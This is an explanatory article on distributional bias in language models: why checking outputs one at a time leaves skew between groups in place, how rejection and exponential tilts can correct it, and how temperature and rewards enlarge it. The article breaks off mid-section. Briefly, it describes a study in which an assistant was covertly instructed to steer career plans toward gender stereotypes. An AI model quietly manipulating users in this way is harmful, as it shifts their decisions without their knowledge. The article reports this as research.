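# Bias in language models trained on unlabelled text: why checking each output does not remove skew between groups

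## Text prediction, random sampling and skew between groups

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train a neural network on a very large amount of writing, and it can then produce text one word at a time. The network learns grammar, facts and how people write about other people, including who tends to be the nurse or the engineer in a story, or the suspect in a police report. Researchers call the unwelcome part of this learning bias. Some bias appears as insults or falsehoods that any reader could identify, but some exists only in the proportions of a large number of outputs, so checking the outputs one by one can't detect it.

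### Prediction and sampling

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, set out the standard method. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries in Gopher's case). The model then treats the probability of the whole text as a product of small predictions:

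P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a real text, and an algorithm adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty for a poor prediction, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If "she" comes next in nine in ten sentences with the same beginning, the best prediction gives "she" a probability of 0.9.

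Training on text prediction does not require anyone to label the text, so developers can use a great deal of it. Gopher's developers trained it on 300 billion tokens from a collection of 2.35 billion documents, made up of web pages, books, news articles and code. They removed poor, repetitive and duplicate documents, but nobody marked which regularities in the text were facts, customs or prejudices. The network receives the capital of France being Paris, brides wearing white and nurses being women in the same form, as words that tend to occur together. Rae and colleagues therefore expected a model trained this way to reflect the biases in its data.

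To generate text, a trained model takes some opening text and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, write this as r ~ P(· | p; τ), meaning that the reply r is a random draw from the model's probabilities after the prompt p. The temperature, τ, makes unlikely tokens rarer when it is low and more common when it is high. At ordinary settings, the same prompt gives a different reply each time.

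If a model writing a story draws the word "she" early on, every later prediction depends on that word, and the character usually stays a woman to the end. The probability of drawing "she" depends on what the opening text mentions. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) gives an example in which the model Apertus-8B-Base continued the sentence "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". "Nurse" and "teacher" were prominent among the continuations for women's names. "Doctor" was associated more with men's names, by 59.3% to 40.7%, and "lawyer" more with women's names, by about the same margin.

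### Base models, assistants and per-output checks

A model trained only to predict text is called a base model, and it is more likely to continue a question than to answer it. When Rae and colleagues gave Gopher only the question "What am I thinking?", one continuation was a first-person account of lying awake on a Friday night, another read like a blog post about films, and a third was a string of further questions. Each could plausibly follow those words on a web page.

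The chat systems that most people know are assistants, which are base models that have undergone post-training. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers or reward it for answers that people or automatic tests prefer. A base model has to be prompted differently from an assistant. Gadhia and colleagues had four successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write stories about workers. They instructed the three post-trained versions to think of someone with a given occupation and write about that person's life. For the base model, they wrote a paragraph announcing such a story, followed by its first words, "The [occupation] is", and let the model continue. Post-training changes a model's behaviour considerably, but it starts from the probabilities that the base model learned, and the base model's occupational stereotypes were still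 present in the last of the four versions.

Developers commonly test what a model writes. A per-output check is any test that passes or blocks one output by looking at that output alone. For example, the Perspective API, a commercial classifier that Rae and colleagues used, scores a text for toxicity, which its makers define as rudeness or disrespect that tends to drive people out of a conversation. A developer who blocks every text that scores above a threshold is using a per-output check. Lists of banned words, fact-checking programs and thoughtful human moderators who read each reply separately are also per-output checks. The moderator has far better judgement than the word list, but both check one text at a time.

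### A thousand stories about a nurse

Suppose people ask an assistant a thousand times for a short story about a nurse. The nurse is a woman in 900 of the stories and a man in 100, and no story contains anything a reader would object to. A moderator who reads one story and finds that the nurse is a woman learns almost nothing about whether the model is skewed, because a model that made half its nurses men would also produce such a story about half the time.

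The 90% figure is invented for illustration, but real models come close to it. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) found in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* that almost all the model-written stories about nurses used "she" and "her". For *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) collected 10,000 short character profiles from each of twelve models, using a prompt that asked for "diverse" profiles. Women made up between 85.8% (GPT-5) and 100% (GPT-4.1 nano) of the nurses.

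Whether 90% is too many depends on the comparison. According to Data USA's *Registered nurses*, women made up 87.8% of registered nurses in the United States in 2024. The imaginary model's share is about two percentage points above that figure and forty points above equal shares. The proportions that someone chooses for such a comparison, or as a goal for training, are the target distribution, and they cannot be determined by counting stories. Models do not always match the labour market. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that women are 21% of American software developers but only 8% of the software developers in a model's answers before any corrective training, which is 13 percentage points below the workforce figure and 42 points below equal shares.

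### What group-level skew is

The Gopher paper, by Rae and colleagues, defined distributional biases as "biases which are not apparent in a single sample ...". Its example was the sentence "The woman is a nurse", which is unobjectionable by itself but becomes a problem if the model links women to certain occupations disproportionately. "Distributional bias" is still the usual term in research papers. A plainer name is group-level skew, meaning a difference in how often or how favourably groups of people appear that is visible only across many outputs. The nurse stories are skewed in how often groups appear. Skew in favourability would occur if a model described people from one country a little more warmly than people from another, while staying polite about both.

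Toxicity is a different problem from skew between groups, because a single text can be toxic on its own. Without a prompt to provoke it, Gopher produced little toxic text, slightly less than its training data contained, but it still associated occupations with genders. A developer who looked only at toxicity scores would have missed that association.

A checker can also catch false statements about a group by reading one output at a time. For example, the registration rules show that "Men cannot register as nurses" is wrong. A story about an invented nurse called Maria makes no claim about nurses in general, so a checker would find nothing to correct in it, or in nine hundred others like it. Someone who reads many of these stories may still infer a mistaken idea of the profession from the proportion of nurses who are women.

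Group-level skew is harder to distinguish from a model serving some users worse than others, because both take many texts to detect. Rae and colleagues measured how well Gopher predicted tweets in language associated with African American speakers and in language associated with White speakers. It did worse on the former, and although larger models did better on both, the gap remained. They discussed this result under distributional bias but called it a distinct way for bias to appear. Group-level skew, as defined above, harms the group a text describes, whoever asked for the text, as in the nurse stories. The gap in predicting tweets instead affects users themselves, who may get a poorer tool whatever they write about.

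These distinctions are rarely so clear in actual outputs. A model can write demeaning sentences and also write them more often about one group, and a per-output check may then catch many of them. The nurse example deliberately excludes demeaning sentences to show a skew in proportions alone.

### Early work, 2019 to 2021

The first systematic studies found both problems together. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave two early language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, openings such as "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as" to complete. They compared women with men, Black with White people, and gay with straight people, using 500 continuations for each group in each of two settings, occupations and respect. Some continuations were crude. In one, a Black man worked as "a pimp for 15 years", while in another a White man worked as a police officer,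 a judge and a prosecutor.

Two standard programs for detecting positive or negative tone rated a sentence about working as a pimp as neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called regard, which records how a text makes its subject look to others, whatever its tone. They defined bias as a systematic difference in regard between groups, so identifying it requires comparing texts about different groups. GPT-2 produced more negative associations for women than for men when prompted about occupations, and the reverse when prompted about respect, so the direction of the skew depended on the prompt.

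OpenAI's own staff were also counting outputs at about the same time. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) collected at least 100 continuations for each prompt and sorted them into categories such as male, female and genderless. GPT-2 mostly made "the criminal" a man. They noted that men were 73% of those arrested in the United States in 2017. As in the nurse example, a similar skew exists in the world, but that alone does not decide whether a model should repeat it. They also wrote that GPT-2's biases "were not obvious prior to analysis", even where the training data could explain them afterwards.

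*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a broader set of tests on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. In one test, the researchers gave the model the words "The [occupation] was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words as the continuation. Male words were more probable for 83% of the occupations; the exceptions included nurse, midwife, receptionist and housekeeper. The average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio was −1.11, which, if the logarithm is natural, means female words were about a third as probable as male ones. With "The competent [occupation] was a", the average was −2.14, or about an eighth as probable. With "incompetent", it was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

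The same paper summarises its findings in the phrase "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". It also reports word counts from 800 continuations of each prompt of the type "She was very". "Beautiful" appeared 158 times near female pronouns, while the average for descriptive words was about 24. Calling a woman beautiful is hardly offensive, and it took hundreds of continuations to show how often the model used the word.

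In October 2020, a few months after that paper, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion. Several participants doubted that one definition of removing bias could suit every use. One participant argued that all datasets are biased, so the task is to deal with the harmful biases according to moral or legal criteria. Some thought that companies such as OpenAI had no standing to choose those criteria for society.

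The summary lists nine possible remedies, including changes to the training data, a separate model to filter the output, fine-tuning, and tags on the data that teach the model to distinguish kinds of content. The participants did not consider any of them a complete solution. They noted, for instance, that a content filter can work against the people it is meant to protect by blocking members of a minority who have reclaimed a slur. The list also does not make the distinction that matters for the nurse stories, between remedies that constrain each output (pointwise constraints) and those that could constrain the proportions of the whole set (distributional constraints).

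Most of the attention since then has gone to four kinds of remedy. Filtering the training data means removing or rebalancing text before the model learns from it. A filter model is a separate model that scores, blocks or ranks what the language model writes. Control codes are labels that developers place before texts in training. Users or developers can later place these labels before a request to steer the model towards a particular kind of text. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller body of text, or towards a stated goal, to shift its probabilities.

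## Why checking outputs one at a time leaves the skew in place

A per-output check can change the proportions in a set of outputs only if it blocks one group's outputs more often than another's. A good check should not do this when the outputs are harmless, so the skew remains. A short calculation shows how much the proportions change when a check treats the groups slightly differently, and what kind of rule could correct the skew.

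### The odds after a check

Suppose that a share s of a model's nurse stories are about women and the rest, 1 − s, are about men. Let w be the pass rate for stories about women, meaning the share of them that the check lets through, and let m be the pass rate for stories about men. Of all the drafts, s × w are then stories about women that pass, and (1 − s) × m are stories about men that pass. Their ratio is the odds of women against men in what readers receive:

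odds after the check = [s / (1 − s)] × [w / m]

The odds after the check are the odds before it times the ratio of the two pass rates. This is true whether the software drops a blocked story or draws a new one in its place, because the replacement comes from the same model and has to pass the same check.

In the nurse example, the odds before the check are 900 women to 100 men, or 9 to 1. If the check blocks one story in ten whatever the nurse's gender, 810 stories about women and 90 about men remain, and women are still 90% of the nurses. If it instead passes 99% of the stories about women and 95% of those about men, 891 and 95 remain, and the share of women rises to 90.4%. With the two pass rates swapped, the share falls from 90% to 89.6%.

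To reach equal shares, stories about women would have to pass the check at one-ninth the rate of stories about men. Even if every story about a man passed, the check would have to block eight in nine of the stories about women, and a moderator looking for harmful text would have no grounds for blocking any of them. A check that passes at least 95% of the stories about each group can only multiply the odds that a story is about a woman by a factor between 0.95 and 1/0.95, which in this example keeps the share of women between 89.5% and 90.5%. Making the check more accurate does not help, because the fewer harmless stories it blocks by mistake, the closer both pass rates come to 100% and the less the proportions can change.

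Checking each output reduces skew more when some of the skew comes from outputs that are bad on their own. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) asked a chatbot version of Gopher the same questions about many groups of people, changing only the group's name, and measured the share of replies about each group that a classifier rated offensive. The chatbot was, for example, offensive more often about white men than about Jainist people. A perfect filter for offensive text would remove this difference by reducing every group's share to zero. Perez and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that language models wrote negative text more often about accountants than about bakers, in a thousand samples for each. They treat both findings as distributional bias, but an offensiveness filter would leave the skew against accountants in place, because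 a filter shouldn't block a merely negative sentence about an accountant.

Real filters also make more mistakes on texts about some groups than about others, so pass rates can differ between groups by more than a few percentage points. The formula still applies. Such errors could push the proportions in either direction, and they would cancel a skew only by coincidence.

### Pointwise and distributional constraints

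Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, gave a precise form to the difference between a requirement on each output and a requirement on the proportions. They write a(x) for the probability that the original model gives to a text x, and p(x) for its probability under the model that the developer would like to have. A feature, φ(x), is a number that a program can compute from one text. The simplest features equal 1 if the text has some property and 0 if it does not. The developer states each requirement as an expected value, which is the average of a feature over everything the model might write, weighted by probability. Their example has two requirements:

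E[φ₁(x)] = 1.0, where φ₁(x) = 1 if x is about sport

E[φ₂(x)] = 0.5, where φ₂(x) = 1 if x mentions a female character

The requirement about sport sets an average score of 1.0, which the model can reach only if every text it can produce scores 1. Khalifa and colleagues call a requirement like this, which applies to each text, a pointwise constraint. A per-output check can enforce it by blocking every text about something else. The requirement about female characters sets an average of 0.5, which makes it a distributional constraint. Any single text scores 0 or 1, so no single text can meet or break the requirement. A checker who sees a text with no female characters cannot tell whether it belongs to the half that should have none.

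*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) calls a slur an instance harm and a skew like the one in the nurse stories a distributional harm. The two need different measurements. An evaluator can count slurs and aim for fewer, but aiming for fewer stories about female nurses would make little sense without also counting the stories about male nurses.

The same difficulty affects reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the average score. Khalifa and colleagues write that such techniques cannot enforce conditions on the whole set of outputs. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) likewise state in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that a developer cannot define a requirement of 50% female mentions when the reward depends on a single text.

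The nurse stories show why. Let every story about a woman earn a reward of u and every story about a man a reward of v. If women are a share s of the nurses, the average reward is

s × u + (1 − s) × v

which is a straight line in s. If u is larger than v, the average is highest when all the nurses are women, and if v is larger, when all of them are men. If the two are equal, the line is flat, and a model with 90% women earns exactly as much as a model with 50%. No choice of u and v makes one half the best share. A more elaborate reward, which also takes account of style or plot, runs into the same problem, because the average reward is always a weighted sum with the probabilities as weights. A model that mixes two kinds of story can't earn more than a model that writes only the better-paid kind.

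### Random rejection and the exponential tilt

A rule that applies to one output at a time can still correct the skew if it rejects harmless outputs at random, at a rate calculated from the whole distribution.

In the nurse example, the rule passes every story about a man and passes each story about a woman with a probability of one in nine. Out of a thousand drafts, it keeps all 100 stories about men and, on average, 100 of the 900 about women, so half of the nurses are women. The model therefore writes about five drafts for every story it delivers, and the software discards about 800 stories even though nobody objected to any of them.

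This rule decides on each story using only that story and a random number. An ordinary per-output check lacks the rule's figure of one in nine, which nobody can get from reading a single story. The figure comes from knowing that the model makes 90% of its nurses women and deciding that the share should be 50%. The randomness matters less than the rate. Keeping a story about a woman only if the story's letter count is divisible by nine would work about as well, since letter count has almost nothing to do with content. A system could also keep a running count of its outputs and reject drafts whenever one group gets too far ahead, but its decisions would then depend on more than the current output.

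Khalifa and colleagues' framework contains the random rule as a special case. They show that the developer should look for a distribution of the form

p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(λφ(x))

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to" and λ is a number that the developer has to find. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Let φ(x) be 1 if the nurse is a woman and 0 if the nurse is a man, and let λ be ln(1/9), which is about −2.2. For a story about a man, exp(λφ(x)) is exp(0), or 1, and the probability stays as it was. For a story about a woman it is exp(−2.2), or one ninth. The total probability is now 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 = 0.2, and dividing everything by 0.2 makes it add up to 1 again, with women and men at 0.5 each. Random rejection carries out the same multiplication by discarding drafts. The total of 0.2 is the share of drafts that survive, which is why each delivered story costs five.

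Many other distributions would also make half the nurses women. Khalifa and colleagues pick this one because it is the closest to the original model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of ln(p(x)/a(x)) over texts x drawn from p, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. They cite a proof that exactly one distribution meets the constraints with the smallest divergence, and that it is a tilt or the limit of such tilts.

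If one in nine of the stories about women takes place on a children's ward, a rule that passes only those stories and all the stories about men also makes half the nurses women, without using random numbers. But every woman in the remaining stories now works with children, so the rule has replaced one stereotype with another. It also diverges more from the original model than the tilt does (1.61 against 0.51). The tilt changes how often stories about women appear but keeps their frequencies relative to one another.

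To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues' algorithm first draws a large sample of texts from the original model, a step that checking outputs one at a time leaves out. It then weights each text by exp(λφ(x)) and adjusts λ until the weighted average of the feature is close to the target. With a single yes-or-no feature, λ can be calculated directly, because exp(λ) is the target odds divided by the current odds. The table applies this formula to several starting points. It includes the share of nurses GPT-5 made women in the character profiles Cao and colleagues collected (85.8%) and the share of American registered nurses who are women (87.8%).

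| Women among the model's nurses | Target | Stories about women that pass | λ | Drafts per delivered story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 11% | −2.20 | 5 |
| 90% | 87.8% | 80% | −0.22 | 1.2 |
| 85.8% | 50% | 17% | −1.80 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 50% | 1% | −4.60 | 50 |

Matching the workforce requires discarding few drafts here because the model is already close to it. As the skew grows, reaching equal shares requires discarding far more. If the model never writes a male nurse, rejecting drafts can't produce one, since the rule only selects among stories the model writes. All the nurses in Cao and colleagues' sample from GPT-4.1 nano were women, so a developer who wanted male nurses from that model and prompt would need another method. Khalifa and colleagues avoid discarding drafts by training a new model to imitate the tilted distribution.

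The right rejection rate also depends on the prompt and the model. If a user asks for a story about a nurse called Maria, rejecting eight drafts in nine because the nurse is a woman would only waste computation. The proportions of women and men may differ in stories about an army nurse, or with a later version of the model, so the developer has to count again.

The same formula limits the earlier claim about rewards. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward to keep a model from drifting far from the original. Korbak and colleagues proved that, when the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence times a strength β, the best possible model is

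p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward. This is a tilt, with r(x)/β in the place of λφ(x). A developer who gives each story about a woman a reward of −2.2 × β, and each story about a man zero, would therefore end up with equal shares if training worked perfectly. The full score of an output now depends on how probable the output is under both the new model and the original, and not only on what it contains.

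Even then, the reward does not specify an equal split. The value −2.2 produces equal shares only if the original model makes 90% of its nurses women. With the same reward, a model that started at 80% would finish at about 31%. Korbak and colleagues similarly observe that the distribution in their formula is a by-product of the reward and of β, a setting with no clear meaning of its own, rather than a target the developer explicitly chose.

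### Whether harmless outputs can do harm together

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still argue that a thousand stories do no harm if each one is harmless, because nobody reads them all. Each user asks for a story about a nurse, receives one, and finds nothing wrong with it.

The strength of this objection depends on the kind of harm. Rauh and colleagues use two terms from earlier research on fairness. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources, opportunities or services, such as loans and jobs. Representational harm occurs when a text portrays people in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity.

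The objection fails for allocational harm. Suppose a thousand employers each ask an assistant to choose between two equally qualified applicants, a woman and a man, and follow its advice. Recommending the man is defensible in each case. But if the assistant recommends the man 900 times, women get 100 of the jobs instead of the 500 that an even split would give them. Each employer sees only one recommendation, so none of them can detect the skew. Rauh and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they reviewed measured this kind of outcome directly.

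Stories about nurses don't allocate resources or opportunities, so the case against them has to rest on how they represent nurses. Rauh and colleagues point out that a text can harm the people it describes even if they never read it, but their example is an explicit stereotype, which a per-output check could catch. Any harm from the nurse stories has to come through what readers take from them. If each story slightly shifts its reader's idea of the profession towards what it shows, the total shift is much the same whether one person reads a thousand stories or a thousand people read one each. If stories have an effect only through repetition, they still affect someone who meets the same pattern every day, though not an occasional user.

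The best-known evidence comes from image search. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) first compared Google's results for 45 occupations with official employment figures. In an occupation where half the workers were women, women made up about 45% of the people in the images. The researchers then asked participants in the United States what percentage of the workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people eight images for each occupation, after manipulating the share of women in each set, and immediately asked again.

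In the statistical model fitted to the answers, the share of women in the images had a weight of 0.070, and the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.803. Kay and colleagues summarise this as a shift of about 7%, which is the predicted difference, in percentage points, between a set of images with no women and a set with only women. Between a set with 50% women and one with 90%, the predicted difference is 2.8 points. The effect was statistically significant but small, and nobody measured whether it lasted beyond the next page of the questionnaire.

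Most people already have a fair idea of who works as a nurse or a police officer, and Kay and colleagues' participants made quite accurate estimates before they saw any images. Images matter more where people know little. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four obscure trades, including peruker, an old word for a wig maker. Before seeing the pictures, the participants tended to assume a man would do such a job. Some sets of pictures had nine men for every woman, and others had equal numbers. After seeing an equal set, participants named a woman as the more likely worker in 58% of cases, compared with 31% after a set that was mostly men.

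When the same participants had to choose between a male and a female applicant for the job, they also chose the woman more often after an equal set. The mostly male sets did not significantly change the initial assumption in that experiment, but in a follow-up with 137 people, sets with 90% men strengthened it and sets with 70% women reversed it. The hiring decisions were hypothetical and the trades were chosen because they were obscure, so the results probably overstate the effect for nurses.

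AI-generated pictures also have this effect. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, from faces showing each combination of gender and three racial groups. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group, which looked at abstract patterns instead, chose him 28.4% of the time before and 27.3% afterwards. It is not yet known whether the change persists.

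All of these experiments used pictures, and text may have a weaker effect. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 people searched Google for descriptions of occupations and then rated how strongly they associated each one with men or women. Those who searched for images finished with stronger gender associations than those who searched for text. Guilbeault and colleagues note that a sentence about a doctor need not mention the doctor's gender, whereas a photograph nearly always suggests one. A model's story about a nurse is closer to the photograph, since it usually has a "she" or a "he" in every paragraph.

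Text from a language model can influence how people judge strangers. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people selected character traits to match photographs of unfamiliar faces, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. In two of the experiments, the advice was a short description of the person, which GPT-3.5 wrote around traits that the researchers had supplied. Stereotypical advice made participants' choices more stereotypical, and advice that went against the stereotypes reversed their initial bias, although it spread less readily. But these participants, like those who looked at images, saw a series of examples. The studies show that a skewed set can influence someone who sees much of it, but they do not fully answer an objection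 about people who see one output each.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan for one fictional student, using a biography that was identical for men and women except for the name and pronouns. Some participants wrote without AI. Others had help from a language model with neutral instructions, or from the same model with hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical occupations. The researchers then measured the share of sentences in each plan that described the student as independent, goal-directed or successful. Since no participant wrote about both a man and a woman, none could have noticed a difference in treatment.

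The difference appeared when Hossain and colleagues pooled the plans. With the biased assistant, plans for men scored 0.242 higher than plans for women on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.117 without AI and 0.032 with the neutral assistant. Nearly all of the widening came from lower scores for women. With the biased assistant, 71% of the plans also recommended an occupation that matched the gender stereotype, more than in either other condition. A checker would find nothing wrong with a plan that advises one capable young woman to go into a caring profession, yet the skew still passed from the model's text into what people wrote.

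The experiment makes it plausible that skew can do harm one reader at a time, but it doesn't establish that the milder skew of an ordinary assistant does. Hossain and colleagues made the assistant biased on purpose. When it wrote plans by itself, the gap between men and women was 0.343, compared with 0.019 for the same model under neutral instructions. Each combination of assistant and gender had only about twenty writers, all from one course at one university. The students also may not have believed what they wrote with an assistant at hand.

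A skewed set of outputs can still be accurate. If 90% of the nurses in a model's stories are women, a reader who assumes the same of real nurses will be close to the American figure. If false belief were the only harm, these stories would do very little, and there would be more reason to object to a model that understates the share of women among software developers. But accurate proportions can also affect people. *An Image of Society* (2021) reports that the proportions of women and people of colour in search results influenced participants' impressions of an occupation and their sense of whether they would belong in it. Someone who considers discouragement a harm therefore has reason to object even to proportions that match the workforce. The same paper also compared search results with the workforce and found little improvement since Kay and colleagues' study, with women making up 42%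 of the people shown for an occupation that was half female.

Kay and colleagues took no position on whether search results should match the workforce or show equal numbers of men and women. They found that participants rated results more highly when the proportions fitted the stereotype, with more men for occupations dominated by men and more women for those dominated by women. A developer who adjusts a system to please its users may therefore make the skew larger.

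## How training, sampling settings and preference training set the size of the skew

If 90% of the nurses a model writes about are women, that share may come directly from its training text. It may also have started lower and grown, because the sampling settings favoured likely words or because developers trained the model further on answers people liked. Each of these steps changes the odds of one group against another in a simple way, so a short calculation can show how much skew it adds.

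### Copying the proportions in the text

Suppose that after a certain opening, the next word in the training text is "she" in a share f of cases and "he" in the rest, and that the model gives "she" a probability of q. The cross-entropy penalty is −ln(q) whenever the next word turns out to be "she" and −ln(1 − q) whenever it is "he". The average penalty is therefore

L(q) = −f × ln(q) − (1 − f) × ln(1 − q)

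The slope of this curve is (1 − f)/(1 − q) − f/q, which is zero only at q = f. With f at 0.9, the average penalty is 0.325 when q is also 0.9. It is 0.693, more than twice as much, for a model that gives both words the same probability. Exaggerating the skew also raises the penalty, to 0.470 at q = 0.99. The penalty grows without limit as q approaches 1, because one sentence in ten still continues with the other word, to which the model gives almost no probability.

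Training on text prediction penalizes a model for having either less or more skew than its training text. A base model that fitted the text perfectly would have exactly the same skew. That skew may differ from the skew in the workforce, because writers mention some people more than others, and because a sentence that appears on a thousand web pages counts a thousand times unless developers remove the duplicates.

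### Whether harmful bias is inevitable

Resnik (2024) bases a much broader claim on this property in the position paper *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, which *Computational Linguistics* published in 2025. Resnik argues that harmful bias follows from what a language model is, and that nobody can remove it without changing the basic design.

A language model is good to the extent that its probabilities are close to those of human writing. To get very close, Resnik argues, a model has to capture much of what lies behind the writing, including racial and gender stereotypes as well as grammar and simple physics. Large models do this by generalising. Resnik's example is *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, which seldom appear together in a text but often appear near the word "outnumbered", so a model can link the two hopeless battles. In the same way, a model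 could associate a gender with an occupation that rarely appears near any pronoun, based on other occupations that appear in similar sentences.

Resnik then takes three statements that are statistically true of nurses in the United States: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means, while the blue clothing and the dress are only usual. Nobody would object to someone using blue clothing to guess who is a nurse, but it would be inappropriate to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. In the training text, all three are only words that tend to occur together. Resnik concludes that a model has no basis for telling them apart, and that models that reproduce harmful bias are doing "what they were meant to do".

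Resnik doubts that later training can repair this. People who rate a model's answers follow instructions that developers wrote, so their ratings replace the biases of a very large number of writers with those of a much smaller group. Norms can also change faster than companies release models. Developers also limit how far the model may move from its original probabilities, because those probabilities contain everything useful it has learned. Resnik compares this effort to squeezing a balloon, and cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

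The paper ends with objections from reviewers and colleagues, one of which is that models may learn the difference between definitions and stereotypes. Resnik admits to having no proof that they don't, but replies that those who claim they do must prove it, with better evidence than a model's own answers to questions about the difference. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument, because the training text contains some evidence from which a model could learn the difference. "Male nurse" is a common phrase while "nurse who doesn't work in healthcare" is not, and the text also includes many complaints about stereotypes.

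For group-level skew, though, it hardly matters whether a model can tell the regularities people object to from the rest. Even if it could do so perfectly, the cross-entropy penalty would still be lowest when it gave "she" a probability of 0.9. The conclusion that text prediction copies the skew therefore does not depend on the disputed step.

The claim that nobody can correct the skew afterwards is harder to defend, because a developer can supply the target from outside the model. An exponential tilt makes half the nurses women without the model having to distinguish a stereotype from a definition. Resnik's balloon is still a fair warning about such corrections, since they fix only the feature that someone thought to count. The rule that kept only the women on the children's ward, for example, also made half the nurses women.

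Critics may also ask for evidence that biased models have harmed anyone. Resnik looked for systematic studies of harm in real use and found surprisingly few, but points out that signs of possible harm are enough to delay a new drug. Resnik answers the objection that people are biased too by arguing that society has long experience of human prejudice but little of what goes on inside a model, and that developers can change a model's design. Resnik also accepts that the conclusion depends on developers training one general model on a huge and largely unselected body of text. The conclusion might be weaker for models trained on selected text.

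### Temperature and top-p

The software that draws the next word can change the proportions without changing the model. At a temperature of T, it replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a choice between two words, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. If "she" has a probability of 60% and "he" 40%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 they become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is 69% against 31%. At T = 0.25 they become 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 to 1.

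| Share of the commoner word at T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 60% | 64% | 69% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 98.8% | 99.98% | 100% |

At temperatures near zero, a model almost always picks the more likely of two options, even if it is only slightly more likely. Developers often choose low temperatures because they want reliable answers, and the increased skew isn't visible in any single answer. Raising the temperature above 1 reduces the skew, but slowly. At T = 2, a 90% share falls to 75%. No temperature can bring the majority share below half, and high temperatures also make nonsense words more likely in the rest of the text.

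These figures are exact only if a single word decides the attribute. Suppose the story begins with the nurse's first name. Twelve women's names have a probability of 5% each, and two men's names have 20% each, so the nurse is a woman in 60% of stories at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the software squares each probability, which gives the women's names a combined weight of 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03, and the men's names 2 × 0.04, or 0.08. Only 27% of the nurses are then women, and near T = 0 none are. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely word, which may not belong to the most likely group. In a real story, the temperature also changes the probabilities of earlier words that affect the choice of name or pronoun, so a developer has to generate stories at the intended temperature and count the women and men.

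With top-p, another common setting, the software ranks the possible next words by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9, and draws only from those. If "she" has a probability of 89% and "he" 11%, both words stay in and their proportions don't change. If "she" has 91%, it reaches the threshold alone, and the software never draws "he". Two models whose probabilities differ by two percentage points can therefore produce different results, with 11% male nurses from one and none from the other.

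In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness in Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022), Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues varied the temperature, top-p and a similar cut-off called top-k, and found that differences between demographic groups changed significantly with the settings. The settings that gave more varied text also gave more text with a negative tone or low regard for its subject.

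### Rewards and the penalty for drifting

Post-training changes the model's own probabilities. With a reward r(x) and a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, the best possible result is Korbak and colleagues' tilt, p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(r(x)/β). Dividing the formula for one group of stories by the formula for the other gives

new odds = old odds × exp((difference in reward)/β)

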